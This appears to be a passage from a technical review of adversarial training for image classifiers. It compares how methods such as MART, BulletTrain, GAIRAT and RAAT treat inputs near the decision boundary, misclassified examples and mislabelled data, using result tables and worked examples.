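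Adding the ordinary loss on unperturbed images restored clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy. As a compromise, Hameed and Buesser save the perturbed image from the first PGD step where the network misclassifies it. This point is usually just past the boundary. They train on both this point and the final adversarial example, each with the original label, and apply the temporal ensembling penalty to both. Saving the point requires only one extra forward pass.

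The table gives accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-18 at its best epoch. All the rows combine weight perturbation with temporal ensembling.

| Dataset | Boundary points added | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 81.06 | 50.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 83.71 | 50.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 56.60 | 27.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 62.50 | 26.57 |
| SVHN | No | 91.53 | 51.57 |
| SVHN | Yes | 92.43 | 51.27 |

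The boundary points raised clean accuracy on all three datasets, by as much as 5.9 points on CIFAR-100, and robust accuracy fell by half a point or less. The protection against overfitting came from the other two techniques. On CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training lost 5.4 points of accuracy under AutoAttack between its best epoch and its last, while the other two techniques together lost 0.2 points without boundary points and 0.1 with them.

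Keeping the stronger example as well seems important. Friendly adversarial training uses only an example from near the boundary. When Xu and colleagues combined it with TRADES, in networks with a different kind of normalization, clean accuracy rose from 84.67% to 86.58%, but robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 49.29% to 48.07%. It is less certain that the saved point has to be near the boundary, because Hameed and Buesser compared it with unperturbed images. An example from a fixed weaker attack might work just as well.

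### Robust accuracy under the same test

Xu and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they trained the main methods on the same architecture, WideResNet-28-10, and tested them all with AutoAttack. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Use of distance | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard adversarial training | None | 85.65 | 71.24 | 53.20 | 16.12 |
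| TRADES | None | 82.92 | 70.68 | 54.28 | 21.59 |
| MMA | Budget for each image | 83.22 | 64.42 | 44.02 | 13.78 |
| GAIRAT | Weight from step count | 86.59 | 64.64 | 38.16 | 7.55 |
| MAIL with TRADES | Weight from probabilities | 83.96 | 69.11 | 50.14 | 16.98 |
| DyART | Distance in the loss | 85.55 | 71.73 | 54.69 | 20.79 |
| DyART without priority | Distance in the loss, equal influence | 85.10 | 71.67 | 54.78 | 21.55 |

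DyART is the only one of these methods that improves on standard adversarial training at 8/255 by using distance, and it gains 1.5 points. It beats TRADES by only 0.4 points in robust accuracy, but by 2.6 points in clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues list results for 12 settings of DyART but ran TRADES at only one. All 12 DyART settings beat standard adversarial training at 8/255, but only half beat TRADES.

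The comparison of DyART with MMA is harder to interpret because no experiment separates the differences between them. Without its priority for small distances, DyART still scores nearly 11 points higher than MMA, although both then train on boundary points with no preference for the nearest images. DyART searches for the boundary more thoroughly, approximates it more closely, corrects for slope, and ignores images more than 16/255 away, whereas MMA's cap was 32/255. The table doesn't show which of these differences matters, but it does suggest that how a method finds and uses boundary points matters more than whether it uses them.

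Adding training data raised robust accuracy much more than any use of distance did. Xu and colleagues trained DyART with ten million extra images generated by a diffusion model and reached a robust accuracy of 63.89% at 8/255 and a clean accuracy of 93.69%. The extra images added about nine points of robust accuracy, roughly six times DyART's gain over standard adversarial training. Xu and colleagues did not run standard adversarial training on the same images, so it is unknown whether using distance still helped with that much data. This result is from 2023, so it doesn't show the best robust accuracy in 2025 or 2026, or whether the leading methods in those years use distance to the boundary.

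## What should be done with inputs the classifier already gets wrong?

Adversarial training methods handle misclassified images differently. MMA trains on them without perturbing them, GAIRAT and MAIL give them the most weight, and BulletTrain, a method for speeding up adversarial training, sets them apart as outliers. The right treatment depends on why the classifier is wrong. Near the boundary, the cause can be a misplaced boundary, an ambiguous input, or a wrong label.

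### One error, three causes

With the earlier boundary 3x + 4y = 10, the point (1.5, 1.2) has a positive label but scores −0.7. Moving the boundary to 3x + 4y = 9.2 raises its score to 0.1. A and B stay on their correct sides, so the classifier now fits all three points, whatever caused the original error.

The cause matters for new inputs that fall between the old line and the new one, in a strip 0.16 wide. Suppose there are 100 of them:

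| Cause of the error | True state of the strip | Errors before the move | Errors after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Misplaced boundary | All inputs are positive | 100 | 0 |
| Ambiguous input | Half the inputs belong to each class | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong label | All inputs are negative | 0 | 100 |

A wrong label far from the boundary can do more damage than one near it. In one step of logistic regression, each point changes the constant term by the gap between its label and its predicted probability. That gap is 0.12 for A, 0.67 for (1.5, 1.2), and almost 1 for the origin if someone has labelled it positive. A line with this slope would also have to pass B to fit the origin.

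### Giving the errors more weight

The best-known argument for emphasizing misclassified inputs comes from Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*. They trained a small network adversarially on CIFAR-10, then selected the 13% of training images that it misclassified even without an attack and an equal number that it classified correctly. They retrained the network several times, each time changing how they treated one of the two groups.

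Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed, as MMA does, drastically lowered robust accuracy, while leaving the correctly classified images unperturbed hardly changed it. Attacking the misclassified images with a single weak step instead of full PGD made almost no difference. Adding a penalty for changes in the prediction under attack raised robust accuracy, and more so when the penalty was applied to the misclassified images.

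Their method, misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART), builds on that penalty. For an image x with label y and a PGD example $\hat x$, the loss is

$$-\ln p_y(\hat x) - \ln\left(1 - \max_{k \neq y} p_k(\hat x)\right) + \lambda\,(1 - p_y(x))\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat x)\right)$$

The first term is the usual loss on the attacked image. The second penalizes the probability of the most likely wrong class, and with only two classes it equals the first. The third penalizes any difference between the predictions for the original and attacked images. Its weight, $1 - p_y(x)$, is 0.12 for A and 0.67 for (1.5, 1.2).

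GAIRAT puts its extra weight on fitting the label, whereas MART puts most of it on keeping the prediction stable, which should limit the harm from a wrong label. MART still adds some pull towards the label, because training can also shrink the third term by raising $p_y(x)$.

The table gives percentage accuracy for a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, with attack results for the best and final versions of each network.

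| Training | Clean | PGD, best | PGD, last | CW, best | CW, last |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.30 | 52.68 | 49.31 | 50.73 | 48.47 |
| TRADES | 84.22 | 56.40 | 53.16 | 51.98 | 51.12 |
| MART | 84.17 | 58.56 | 57.39 | 54.58 | 54.53 |

MART beats TRADES by 2 to 4 points of robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy. A gradient-free attack did no better than PGD, which is evidence against gradient masking. But none of these figures comes from AutoAttack, and MMA and GAIRAT lost their reported advantages when tested with it. The size of MART's gain is therefore uncertain.

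It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the emphasis on errors. Robust accuracy fell when Wang, Zou and colleagues removed the weight $1 - p_y(x)$, so the emphasis contributes. But robust accuracy also fell substantially when they dropped the second term, which treats every image alike.

*A3T* (2022) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion and trains on misclassified images perturbed to lower their loss, which reduces their effect on the boundary. It attributes these errors to nearby examples of another class, and argues that attacking a misclassified image makes it even harder to classify, so the boundary has to bend in complicated ways and the network overfits. In the worked example, an attack with a maximum-norm budget of 0.1 moves (1.5, 1.2) to (1.4, 1.1), which doubles its distance from the line on the wrong side. A change of the same size that lowers the loss moves it to (1.6,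 1.3), exactly on the line.

Another option is to train on these inputs without using their correct labels. *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (2020) does this for networks whose predictions come with a proof that no small change to the input can alter them. For a misclassified image, it uses the network's own prediction as the target, which keeps the output stable around the image but leaves the error in place.

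### Removing them

An older idea is to delete suspicious examples before training. *Smoothing Decision Boundaries to Avoid Overfitting in Neural Network Training* (el Hindi and AL-Akhras, 2011) tested this on 21 small datasets, deleting what it called border instances. Its best filter removes every example whose class differs from that of most of its three nearest neighbours, and repeats until no such example remains. An example right beside the boundary survives if its neighbours share its class, so the filter removes examples that a nearest-neighbour classifier would get wrong.

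They also changed some of the labels at random to see how the filter coped. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Labels changed | Trained on all data | Trained after deletion |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 67.87 | 71.68 |
| 5% | 63.07 | 70.95 |
| 10% | 57.42 | 67.82 |
| 20% | 50.46 | 62.64 |

The benefit grows from 3.8 points to 12.2 as the labels get worse, which suggests that the filter works largely by removing mislabeled examples. It can also remove useful ones. On a dataset of liver disorders, with no labels changed, accuracy fell from 65.29% to 59.99%. The networks had at most ten hidden units, so these results are weak evidence about large modern networks.

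Smith and Martinez (2011), in *Improving Classification Accuracy by Identifying and Removing Instances that Should Be Misclassified*, tried to delete likely errors and keep the other examples near the border. Their filter removes an example only if its features fit another class better and it meets at least one of two further conditions. Either more than 80% of its neighbours have a different label, or a decision tree has to isolate it to classify it correctly and would otherwise put it in a leaf where its class is in the minority.

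After the likely errors were removed, average accuracy across 53 datasets and nine learning algorithms rose from 78.5% to 79.8%. On the border points that stayed in the training data, it rose from 69.0% to 71.6%, so the removal seems to have put the boundary in a better place for the difficult examples around those errors. However, the filter was apparently run on each whole dataset before the split into training and test sets, so the test labels could have influenced which training examples were kept. This may exaggerate the gain.

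Researchers have returned to deleting frequently misclassified inputs in adversarial training. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training. Removing the hardest 10,000 raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the easiest 10,000 instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%.

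Wrong labels cannot be the main reason hard images work so badly in adversarial training. Without adversarial training, a network trained on only the 10,000 hardest images classified 77.60% of test images correctly, almost as many as one trained on the 10,000 easiest (78.46%), so most of the hard images must have correct labels. With adversarial training, a network trained on only hard images classified 19.92% of clean test images correctly. Under attack its accuracy was 8.68%, which is worse than guessing.

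So a network can learn some correctly labeled images in normal training but not under attack. Lee and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier, in which an attack makes hard examples harder but barely affects easy ones. In the worked example, an attack with a Euclidean budget of 0.2 lowers a positive point's score by 1. This increases the gap between point A's label and its predicted probability from 0.12 to 0.27, while the gap for a point that scores 10 stays below 0.0002.

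They also found that adversarially trained networks memorize hard images. A network trained on the 5,000 hardest images classified up to 100% of them correctly under attack, while a network trained without them classified about 0% correctly. Fitting such images lowers the training error but doesn't help the network classify similar ones.

Differences between the experiments may explain why these results seem to conflict with MART's. Wang, Zou and colleagues kept misclassified images in training without attacking them, which lowered robust accuracy. Training on those unattacked images may have led the network to rely on patterns that an attack can alter. Lee and colleagues removed the hard images, so the network could not learn such patterns from them.

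Deletion is hard to tune. Robust accuracy began to fall once Lee and colleagues removed more than about 20% of the images, and the best share to remove changed with the perturbation budget. They also tried a gentler treatment, label smoothing, which gives the labelled class a target of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 over all the classes. Smoothing the labels of the hardest images raised robust accuracy about as much as deletion did, with a smaller loss of clean accuracy. Their final method smooths each label in proportion to the image's difficulty, so it needs no cut-off.

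Deleting ambiguous inputs can also make a classifier overconfident. *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026), which studies a way of limiting the influence of single training examples, divided its training data into mislabelled, ambiguous and clean examples. Removing either the mislabelled or the ambiguous examples raised test accuracy, but removing the ambiguous ones also made the model overconfident, probably because it learns from those examples where its confidence should be low.

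### Averaging with the neighbours

It is also possible to leave the training data and the network alone and change only how the network makes its predictions. Schneider (2023), in *Improving Classifier Decision Boundaries Using Nearest Neighbors*, finds the three training images whose features are most similar to those of a new image. The final prediction is a weighted average,

$$0.88\,f(x) + 0.12 \cdot \frac{f(x_1) + f(x_2) + f(x_3)}{3}$$

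where f is the network's output and $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the neighbours. If the outputs are probabilities and there are only two classes, this can correct an error only when the network already gives the right class a probability of at least 43%. It therefore affects only inputs close to a tie.

The gains are small. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 85.4% in one network and from 81.6% to 82.5% in another. The largest improvement was from 50.5% to 53.6% on CIFAR-100, with a different weighting. For three standard networks trained on ImageNet, accuracy rose by 0.05 to 0.10 points. When Schneider scrambled 32% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, the second network gained 2.6 points.

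The method offers little protection against attacks. PGD reduced one ImageNet network's accuracy to 0.99%, and averaging raised it to 1.19%. The best result under PGD was a rise from 11.3% to 15.0% on CIFAR-100. These were standard attacks, and an attack designed to fool the averaged prediction might remove even this gain.

Schneider explains the gains by claiming that boundaries run through regions with little training data, where a few examples determine their exact position. The measurements weakly support the claim that data is sparse near boundaries. In one ImageNet network, the average distance to the three neighbours was 3.99 for correctly classified images, 4.10 for misclassified ones and 4.15 for those whose prediction changed. Testing whether a few examples determine a boundary's position would require removing the few examples near a stretch of it, retraining, and measuring how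 far it moved.

### Telling the causes apart

The most direct test is to have several people relabel the input without seeing its existing label. If they agree on a different label, the original is probably wrong. If they disagree, the input is ambiguous. If they all choose the existing label, the classifier is wrong. A majority vote alone would hide the difference between the first two cases, because three to two gives the same label as five to zero.

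Comparing models can help show why an input is misclassified. Smith and Martinez define an example's hardness as the share of nine learning algorithms that misclassify it. An example that only one algorithm gets wrong points to a fault in that algorithm's boundary. If all nine misclassify it, the label may be wrong, or the example may be ambiguous or unlike the rest of its class.

A third approach is to follow the classifier's behaviour during training. *Dataset Cartography*, which Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) developed for language data, records the probability that the model gives to an example's label after each epoch. The average over E epochs is called confidence, and the standard deviation is called variability:

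$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \hat\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(p_e(y_i \mid x_i) - \hat\mu_i\right)^2}$$

Three invented examples show the typical patterns over five epochs:

| Type | Probability of the label in each epoch | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Easy to learn | 0.70, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Ambiguous | 0.30, 0.80, 0.40, 0.70, 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
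| Hard to learn | 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Swayamdipta and colleagues found that ambiguous examples helped models perform well and that hard-to-learn ones were often data errors. "Ambiguous" here means that the model's predictions varied during training, and people may not find the same examples ambiguous. *Curriculum Learning and Pseudo-Labeling Improve the Generalization of Multi-Label Arabic Dialect Identification* (2026) applies the method to sentences that are acceptable in more than one dialect, and predicts that some of them will appear hard to learn. If so, deleting the hard-to-learn group would remove valid examples along with the errors.

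Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, tested how well training behaviour separates wrong labels from difficult but correct ones. They first tried entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probabilities over the classes. Entropy stayed high for mislabelled images, but it could follow almost the same curve for a difficult image with a correct label. They therefore add up the entropy over all epochs, counting it as positive when the prediction matches the label and negative when it does not. A difficult image usually starts with negative values and ends with positive ones, while a mislabelled image stays negative.

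The method's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged images that are mislabelled and the share of mislabelled images that the method flags. On chest X-rays, with a majority vote of five radiologists as the reference, it scored 83.59%, compared with 80.34% for the next best method. On a version of CIFAR-100 that contains real human labelling mistakes, it scored 81.41%, compared with 79.21%.

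The results were much worse when errors were rare. Li and colleagues changed 10% of the labels on a set of skin lesion photographs, mostly to classes that a classifier tends to confuse, and the score was 47.75%. If the two shares were equal, deleting every flagged image would have removed more correctly labeled images than mislabeled ones. It is therefore better to have people check the flagged images.

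The measure also gives too little weight to confident disagreement with a label. Entropy is close to zero when a network is confident, so an epoch in which the network is 99% sure the label is wrong counts for less than one in which it is uncertain. *LiLAW* (2025) shows mislabelled images of this kind, for which the model becomes increasingly confident in the true class. Li and colleagues exclude ambiguous labels, so their results cover only two of the three causes.

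Difficulty alone is weak evidence of a wrong label in language data too. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that the most difficult human-preference examples made the language models trained on them worse. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not help. Some of those labels could still be wrong, because reversing them all would also have spoiled the correct ones, but mislabelling does not seem to be the main problem.

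### Why near-boundary labels need checking

Methods that concentrate on near-boundary inputs also magnify the effect of labelling mistakes in those inputs. If a misclassified digit has a wrong label, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's repair for MNIST adds another wrongly labelled input very close to it, and GAIRAT would give the digit far more weight than a correctly classified digit far from the boundary.

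Schneider cites a 2022 study by Oyen and colleagues, which found that a small amount of label noise can sharply reduce a classifier's accuracy when it is concentrated near the boundaries. Errors can cluster there by accident, because people make more mistakes on inputs that resemble two classes. Someone can also corrupt the training data deliberately to distort the model, which is called data poisoning. A team that collects difficult examples from the public or from an unverified supplier is exposed to this risk.

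People should check the labels of collected near-boundary inputs before retraining and record where each input came from. Generated points need the same check, because a point can cross into another class while keeping the label of the input it came from. If reviewers cannot agree on a label, splitting it between the classes is safer than forcing a choice. After retraining, the classifier should be tested on a separate set with verified labels and enough near-boundary inputs to reveal damage there, since a few bad training labels may barely change overall accuracy.

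## Which training points does robustness depend on?

Adversarial training with a ten-step attack needs about eleven times as many gradient calculations as ordinary training, ten to perturb each image and one to update the network. If robustness depends on only some of the images, attacking the others wastes most of that computation. GAIRAT gives images near the boundary more weight and MMA gives them smaller perturbations, but comparing the methods' results doesn't show which images matter. Other studies test this more directly by withholding the attack from some images, weakening it, or deleting the images, and then measuring accuracy.

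### Withholding the attack from one group

*BulletTrain* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sorts training images by how the current network handles them. The network misclassifies outliers even without an attack. It classifies boundary examples correctly, but an attack with the full budget changes its prediction. It classifies robust examples correctly even under that attack. In the earlier example, with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, A and B are boundary examples and (1.5, 1.2) is an outlier. A positive point that scores 10 is robust because it lies 2.0 from the line.

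Hua and colleagues tested the importance of each group on MNIST, using a small network and a maximum-norm budget of 0.3. Training with seven PGD steps on every image gave 90.6% robust accuracy against a stronger attack with 100 steps and 20 restarts. They then left one group unattacked and tried between zero and seven steps for the other two. The table gives the best result in each case.

| Group left unattacked | Best robust accuracy |
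|---|---:|
| None | 90.6% |
| Boundary examples | No more than 40% |
| Robust examples | 89.2% |
| Outliers | About 91.6% |

The drop of at least 50 points is strong evidence that robustness depends on attacking the training images that lie within the perturbation budget of the decision boundary. The one-point gain from leaving the outliers alone is weak evidence, because it comes from comparing the best of many settings with a single baseline.

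The outlier result also seems to conflict with the experiments behind MART, in which leaving misclassified CIFAR-10 images unattacked drastically lowered robust accuracy. The difference may arise because those experiments chose the misclassified images in advance, while Hua and colleagues sort each batch anew, so an image gets attacked as soon as the network classifies it correctly.

### Giving close images more attack steps

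BulletTrain sorts images by the variance of their class probabilities, which it makes negative if the prediction is wrong. The network computes these probabilities anyway, whereas attacking the images to sort them would use up the time that BulletTrain is meant to save. With two classes, the variance is zero on the boundary, 0.14 at point A, and almost 0.25 for a very confident prediction.

This measure is less reliable with ten classes. An image with a 50% chance of belonging to each of two classes is on the boundary and has a variance of 0.04. An image with a 40% chance for the correct class and 6.7% for each of the other nine is far from a tie, but its variance is only 0.01. Hua and colleagues found that the measure usually put the three groups in the right order, with some overlap.

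BulletTrain decides where the boundary group ends by estimating the share of robust examples from the robust accuracy on recent batches. It multiplies this share by 0.8 as a precaution, so the boundary group includes some images that would have withstood the attack. Boundary examples get ten PGD steps, robust examples get at most two, and outliers get none.

The table shows the results for a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. The speed-up compares measured training times.

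| Training | Share treated as boundary | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Speed-up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TRADES | – | 84.92% | 56.61% | 1× |
| TRADES with BulletTrain, two steps on robust examples | 28% | 85.89% | 56.35% | 2.2× |
| TRADES with BulletTrain, no steps on robust examples | 26% | 87.50% | 52.10% | 2.7× |
| MART | – | 84.17% | 57.39% | 1× |
| MART with BulletTrain, two steps on robust examples | 30% | 86.60% | 58.74% | 1.9× |

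With two steps on the robust examples, BulletTrain cut TRADES training time from about 45 hours to 20 with almost no loss of robust accuracy. The result held under a 1,000-step PGD attack, where robust accuracy was 54.41% with BulletTrain and 54.49% without it. Hua and colleagues report no AutoAttack results.

Leaving the robust examples unattacked during training lowered robustness by 4.5 points. Robustness therefore also depends on images outside the boundary group, although a weak attack on them is enough. One reason may be that an image stays robust only while training keeps the boundary away from it.

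Which images get the steps also matters. Giving every image three steps made training 2.5 times as fast but lowered robust accuracy to 53.52%. BulletTrain with five steps on boundary examples and two on robust ones was 2.7 times as fast and reached 56.17% robust accuracy. These comparisons don't include a version that gives the extra steps to randomly chosen images.

The same sorting helps when training a classifier to withstand blur, noise and similar damage. AugMix, a method that trains on altered copies of each image, kept an accuracy of 88.8% on damaged CIFAR-10 images when it used only 35% of the training images for its most compute-intensive step. Training time fell from 1.82 to 1.08 hours.

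### Selecting images before training

Jia, Poskitt and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting adversarial training in safety-critical systems through boundary data selection*, choose training images before adversarial training begins. Their method, RAST-AT, applies one FGSM step to each image using a simple model they have already trained. If the model's prediction changes, the image and its adversarial version go into the training set. They discard the other images, so nobody has to label them. The rule uses the model's predictions instead of correct labels, so it can also select images the model misclassifies.

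The RAST-AT abstract reports 68.67% faster training on CIFAR-10, without naming the slower method. In one comparison with reportedly comparable results, training took 42.55 seconds with RAST-AT, 149.00 with PGD adversarial training and 86.48 with a faster one-step version. RAST-AT therefore took 71% less time than the first and 51% less than the second, so the 68.67% figure seems to come from another comparison.

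Jia and colleagues also report that their attack-based method gave 7% higher robustness than other selection methods when each selected 4% of the training data. The other methods are also meant to find images near the boundary, using low confidence or random noise added to the images. The comparison therefore suggests that an attack is a better way to find such images, but it doesn't show how much they help.

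The practical test used a robot arm that uses a camera to find cards and pick them up. An attacker can add a printed patch that confuses the arm's object detector. After training with RAST-AT, the arm withstood 60% of the attacks meant to make it miss the card but only 20% of those meant to steer it towards a person's hand. A patch changes a small area by a large amount, so these results are weak evidence of how well the arm would withstand small changes spread over a whole image.

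### Attacking a quarter of each batch

Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, keep every image in training but attack only a quarter of each batch. One of their rules favours small logit margins. It draws images at random, with each image's chance proportional to

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{|m(x)| + c}$$

where m is the logit margin and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Point A gets a weight of 0.5, and the misclassified point (1.5, 1.2) gets 1.43. If someone has labelled the origin positive, its weight is only 0.1, because it is far from the line. GAIRAT would give both misclassified points nearly the highest possible weight.

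The other rule compares gradients and favours images that would push the network's weights in roughly the same direction as the whole batch would. Under both rules, the loss also includes the unperturbed version of every image.

Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, later reran the small-margin rule alongside their own method, AGAT. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Except in the first two rows, the original test attacked 25% of each batch and the rerun attacked 20%.

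| Images attacked in training | Original, clean | Original, PGD | Rerun, clean | Rerun, PGD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 89.27 | 11.55 | 83.46 | 0.00 |
| All | 78.73 | 38.02 | 73.87 | 36.09 |
| Random | 71.28 | 30.23 | 71.44 | 31.95 |
| Small logit margin | 79.32 | 40.25 | 73.56 | 31.92 |
| Gradient matches the batch | 73.48 | 32.19 | – | – |
| Unstable under augmentation (AGAT) | – | – | 74.40 | 38.49 |

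In the original test, attacking only images with small margins gave robust accuracy 10 points higher than attacking randomly chosen images, and also higher than attacking every image. In the rerun, it did no better than random choice. Results on the rerun's other datasets were mixed. When 20% of each batch was attacked, choosing images with small margins did 2.6 points better than random choice on CIFAR-100 and 2.9 points worse on Tiny-ImageNet.

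Neither test is strong. An ordinary network kept 11.55% accuracy under Ye and colleagues' attack, whereas other studies report zero at this budget, so the attack may have been too weak. Ye and colleagues also list AutoAttack among their attacks but report only PGD results. In both tests, attacking every image during training gave a robust accuracy below 39%. Chen and colleagues reached 47.25% under AutoAttack with a similar network, so the networks in these tests may not have been trained well enough to show what the selection rule does.

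Attacking only some of the images saves less training time than the share attacked suggests. Ye and colleagues cut training time on CIFAR-10 by 22%, from 255.62 to 198.53 minutes, though they call the saving nearly twofold. In the rerun, the small-margin rule took about 100 minutes, compared with 19 for attacking every image. Computing a logit margin requires only a forward pass, so the slowdown probably comes from the code.

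### Selecting unstable images

AGAT ranks images by how much the network's logits change when the image changes. For each image x, it makes an altered version T(x) by flipping, shifting, distorting or partly erasing it, and computes

$$s(x) = \frac{\|z(x) - z(T(x))\|_2}{\|x - T(x)\|_2 + \eta}$$

where z is the list of logits and η is a small constant. PGD then attacks the 20% or 30% of each batch with the highest scores.

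Asante and colleagues use a simple linear classifier to prove that, as described earlier, a point with a large logit margin can still be close to the decision boundary if the slope is steep.

But AGAT's score has the opposite weakness, because it estimates the slope and ignores the margin. In the example 3x + 4y = 10, the slope is the same everywhere, so A and a point 2.0 from the line get equal scores for the same small change. Dividing the margin by the slope would use both, but Asante and colleagues did not test this.

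They also prove that s(x) cannot exceed the steepest rate of change near the image if T(x) stays in the neighbourhood. But flipping or partly erasing an image usually moves it far outside the attack's budget, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the network is unstable within that budget.

Training with AGAT produced more robust networks than attacking every image on three of the four datasets. When AGAT attacked 20% of each batch, robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack was 18.27% on CIFAR-100, compared with 14.21% for attacking every image, and 12.90% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 8.81%. On MNIST it was slightly lower, at 93.52% compared with 93.86%. There are no AutoAttack results, and the weak baseline on CIFAR-10 makes it doubtful that the gains would hold in better-trained networks.

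Compared with attacking every image, AGAT cut training time from 19 minutes to about 16 on CIFAR-10 (14%) and from 37 minutes to about 16 on CIFAR-100 (56%). The two datasets have the same number of training images at the same size, so the baseline probably ran for more epochs on CIFAR-100. If it did, the larger saving is partly due to those extra epochs.

### Weakening the attack on the closest images

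Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, define closeness much more strictly. They call a correctly classified image a boundary sample if an attack with a budget of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual size, changes the model's prediction. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD and left misclassified images unperturbed. In further runs, they reduced the perturbation to 0.8/255 or zero, either for the boundary samples or for the other correctly classified images.

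Weakening the attack on the boundary samples hardly changed robust accuracy, and a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images sharply reduced robust accuracy. The paper plots these results as curves without giving exact values or the number of images in each group.

There were probably few boundary samples. Xu and colleagues' results for standard adversarial training imply that about 6.6% of the test images were correctly classified and within 2/255 of the boundary. If those images were spread evenly over that distance, fewer than 3% of the test images would be within 0.8/255. Wang and colleagues used a different network and different images, so this is only a rough guide.

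If the share was that low, the experiment compared weakening the attack on a few per cent of the images with weakening it on most of them. Weakening it on an equally small random group might also have had little effect. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that full attacks on the very closest images are unnecessary, but it doesn't show that these images matter less per image than the others.

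Wang and colleagues suggest that a full attack on an image so close to the boundary produces a perturbation with no pattern that the network can apply to new images, so fitting it complicates the boundary and lowers clean accuracy. Another explanation, from MMA's theory, is that training on a point far beyond the boundary doesn't necessarily move the boundary away from the image.

### RAAT

Wang and colleagues use this result in a training method called Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT). Its stated ideal is that a network's internal representation should change in proportion to the perturbation. If h(x) is the output of any layer and Δ is the full adversarial perturbation, then

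$$h(x + \mu\Delta) - h(x) = \mu\,\big(h(x + \Delta) - h(x)\big)$$

for every μ between 0 and 1. Half the perturbation should produce half the change, provided that the predicted class stays the same. Training doesn't impose this equation directly. RAAT approaches it in two ways:

1. It attacks each image with a budget of 0.8/255. If the prediction is still correct, RAAT trains on a full attack with a budget of 8/255. Otherwise, it trains on the weak attack.
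2. It makes two randomly cropped or flipped versions of the image, $x_1$ and $x_2$, attacks both to get $\hat x_1$ and $\hat x_2$, and mixes the results. The prediction for the mixture should match the same mixture of the predictions for the unattacked versions.

The loss for a correctly classified image is

$$\mathrm{CE}(p(\hat x), y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(p(\beta \hat x_1 + (1-\beta)\hat x_2)\,\|\,\beta p(x_1) + (1-\beta)p(x_2)\big)$$

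Here $\hat x$ is the attacked image from the first step, β is a random mixing proportion, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ. The weight λ is 1 in the experiments.

In the basic version of the loss, an image that is already misclassified normally fails the first test, so RAAT trains on a weak attack for it too. In CIFAR-10, misclassified images probably outnumber boundary samples by several to one. Some of the benefit attributed to boundary samples may therefore come from using weaker attacks on misclassified images.

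Unlike the selective training studies above, Wang and colleagues report AutoAttack results. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-18 at 8/255, averaged over three runs. Cons-AT is an earlier method that trains the network to make similar predictions for two attacked versions of the same image, without treating boundary samples differently.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
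|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.92 | 46.74 | 56.56 | 25.02 |
| TRADES | 79.67 | 47.62 | 55.39 | 24.51 |
| Cons-AT | 83.42 | 47.72 | 58.53 | 25.39 |
| RAAT | 83.69 | 47.94 | 58.53 | 25.65 |

RAAT improves both clean and robust accuracy over standard adversarial training, but only by 0.6 to 2.0 points. Its lead over Cons-AT is at most 0.3 points, about as much as results vary between runs. Wang and colleagues report that each of RAAT's two parts helped when they tested it separately. The comparison with Cons-AT suggests that treating boundary samples differently adds little once training also encourages consistent predictions.

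A version built on ReBAT, a stronger existing method, did somewhat better. With a PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18, it raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.72% to 51.65% and clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76%. In the same comparison, GAIRAT and MMA both scored below 38% under AutoAttack, although they treat images near the boundary in opposite ways.

### Keeping only part of the data

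A coreset is a subset of the training data chosen to replace the whole set. In *Mind the Boundary*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2024) build one from the images nearest the decision boundary, by analogy with support vectors. They train a network on all the data, then count the PGD steps needed to make it misclassify each image. The images with the lowest counts form the coreset, called BoundarySet. Images the network already misclassifies have a count of zero, so they are included first.

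They argue that a network trained on the coreset should have the same boundary as one trained on everything. They prove that the two networks' error rates differ by at most the share of new inputs on which the networks disagree. For example, if the networks disagree on 2% of inputs and one is 94% accurate, the other is between 92% and 96% accurate.

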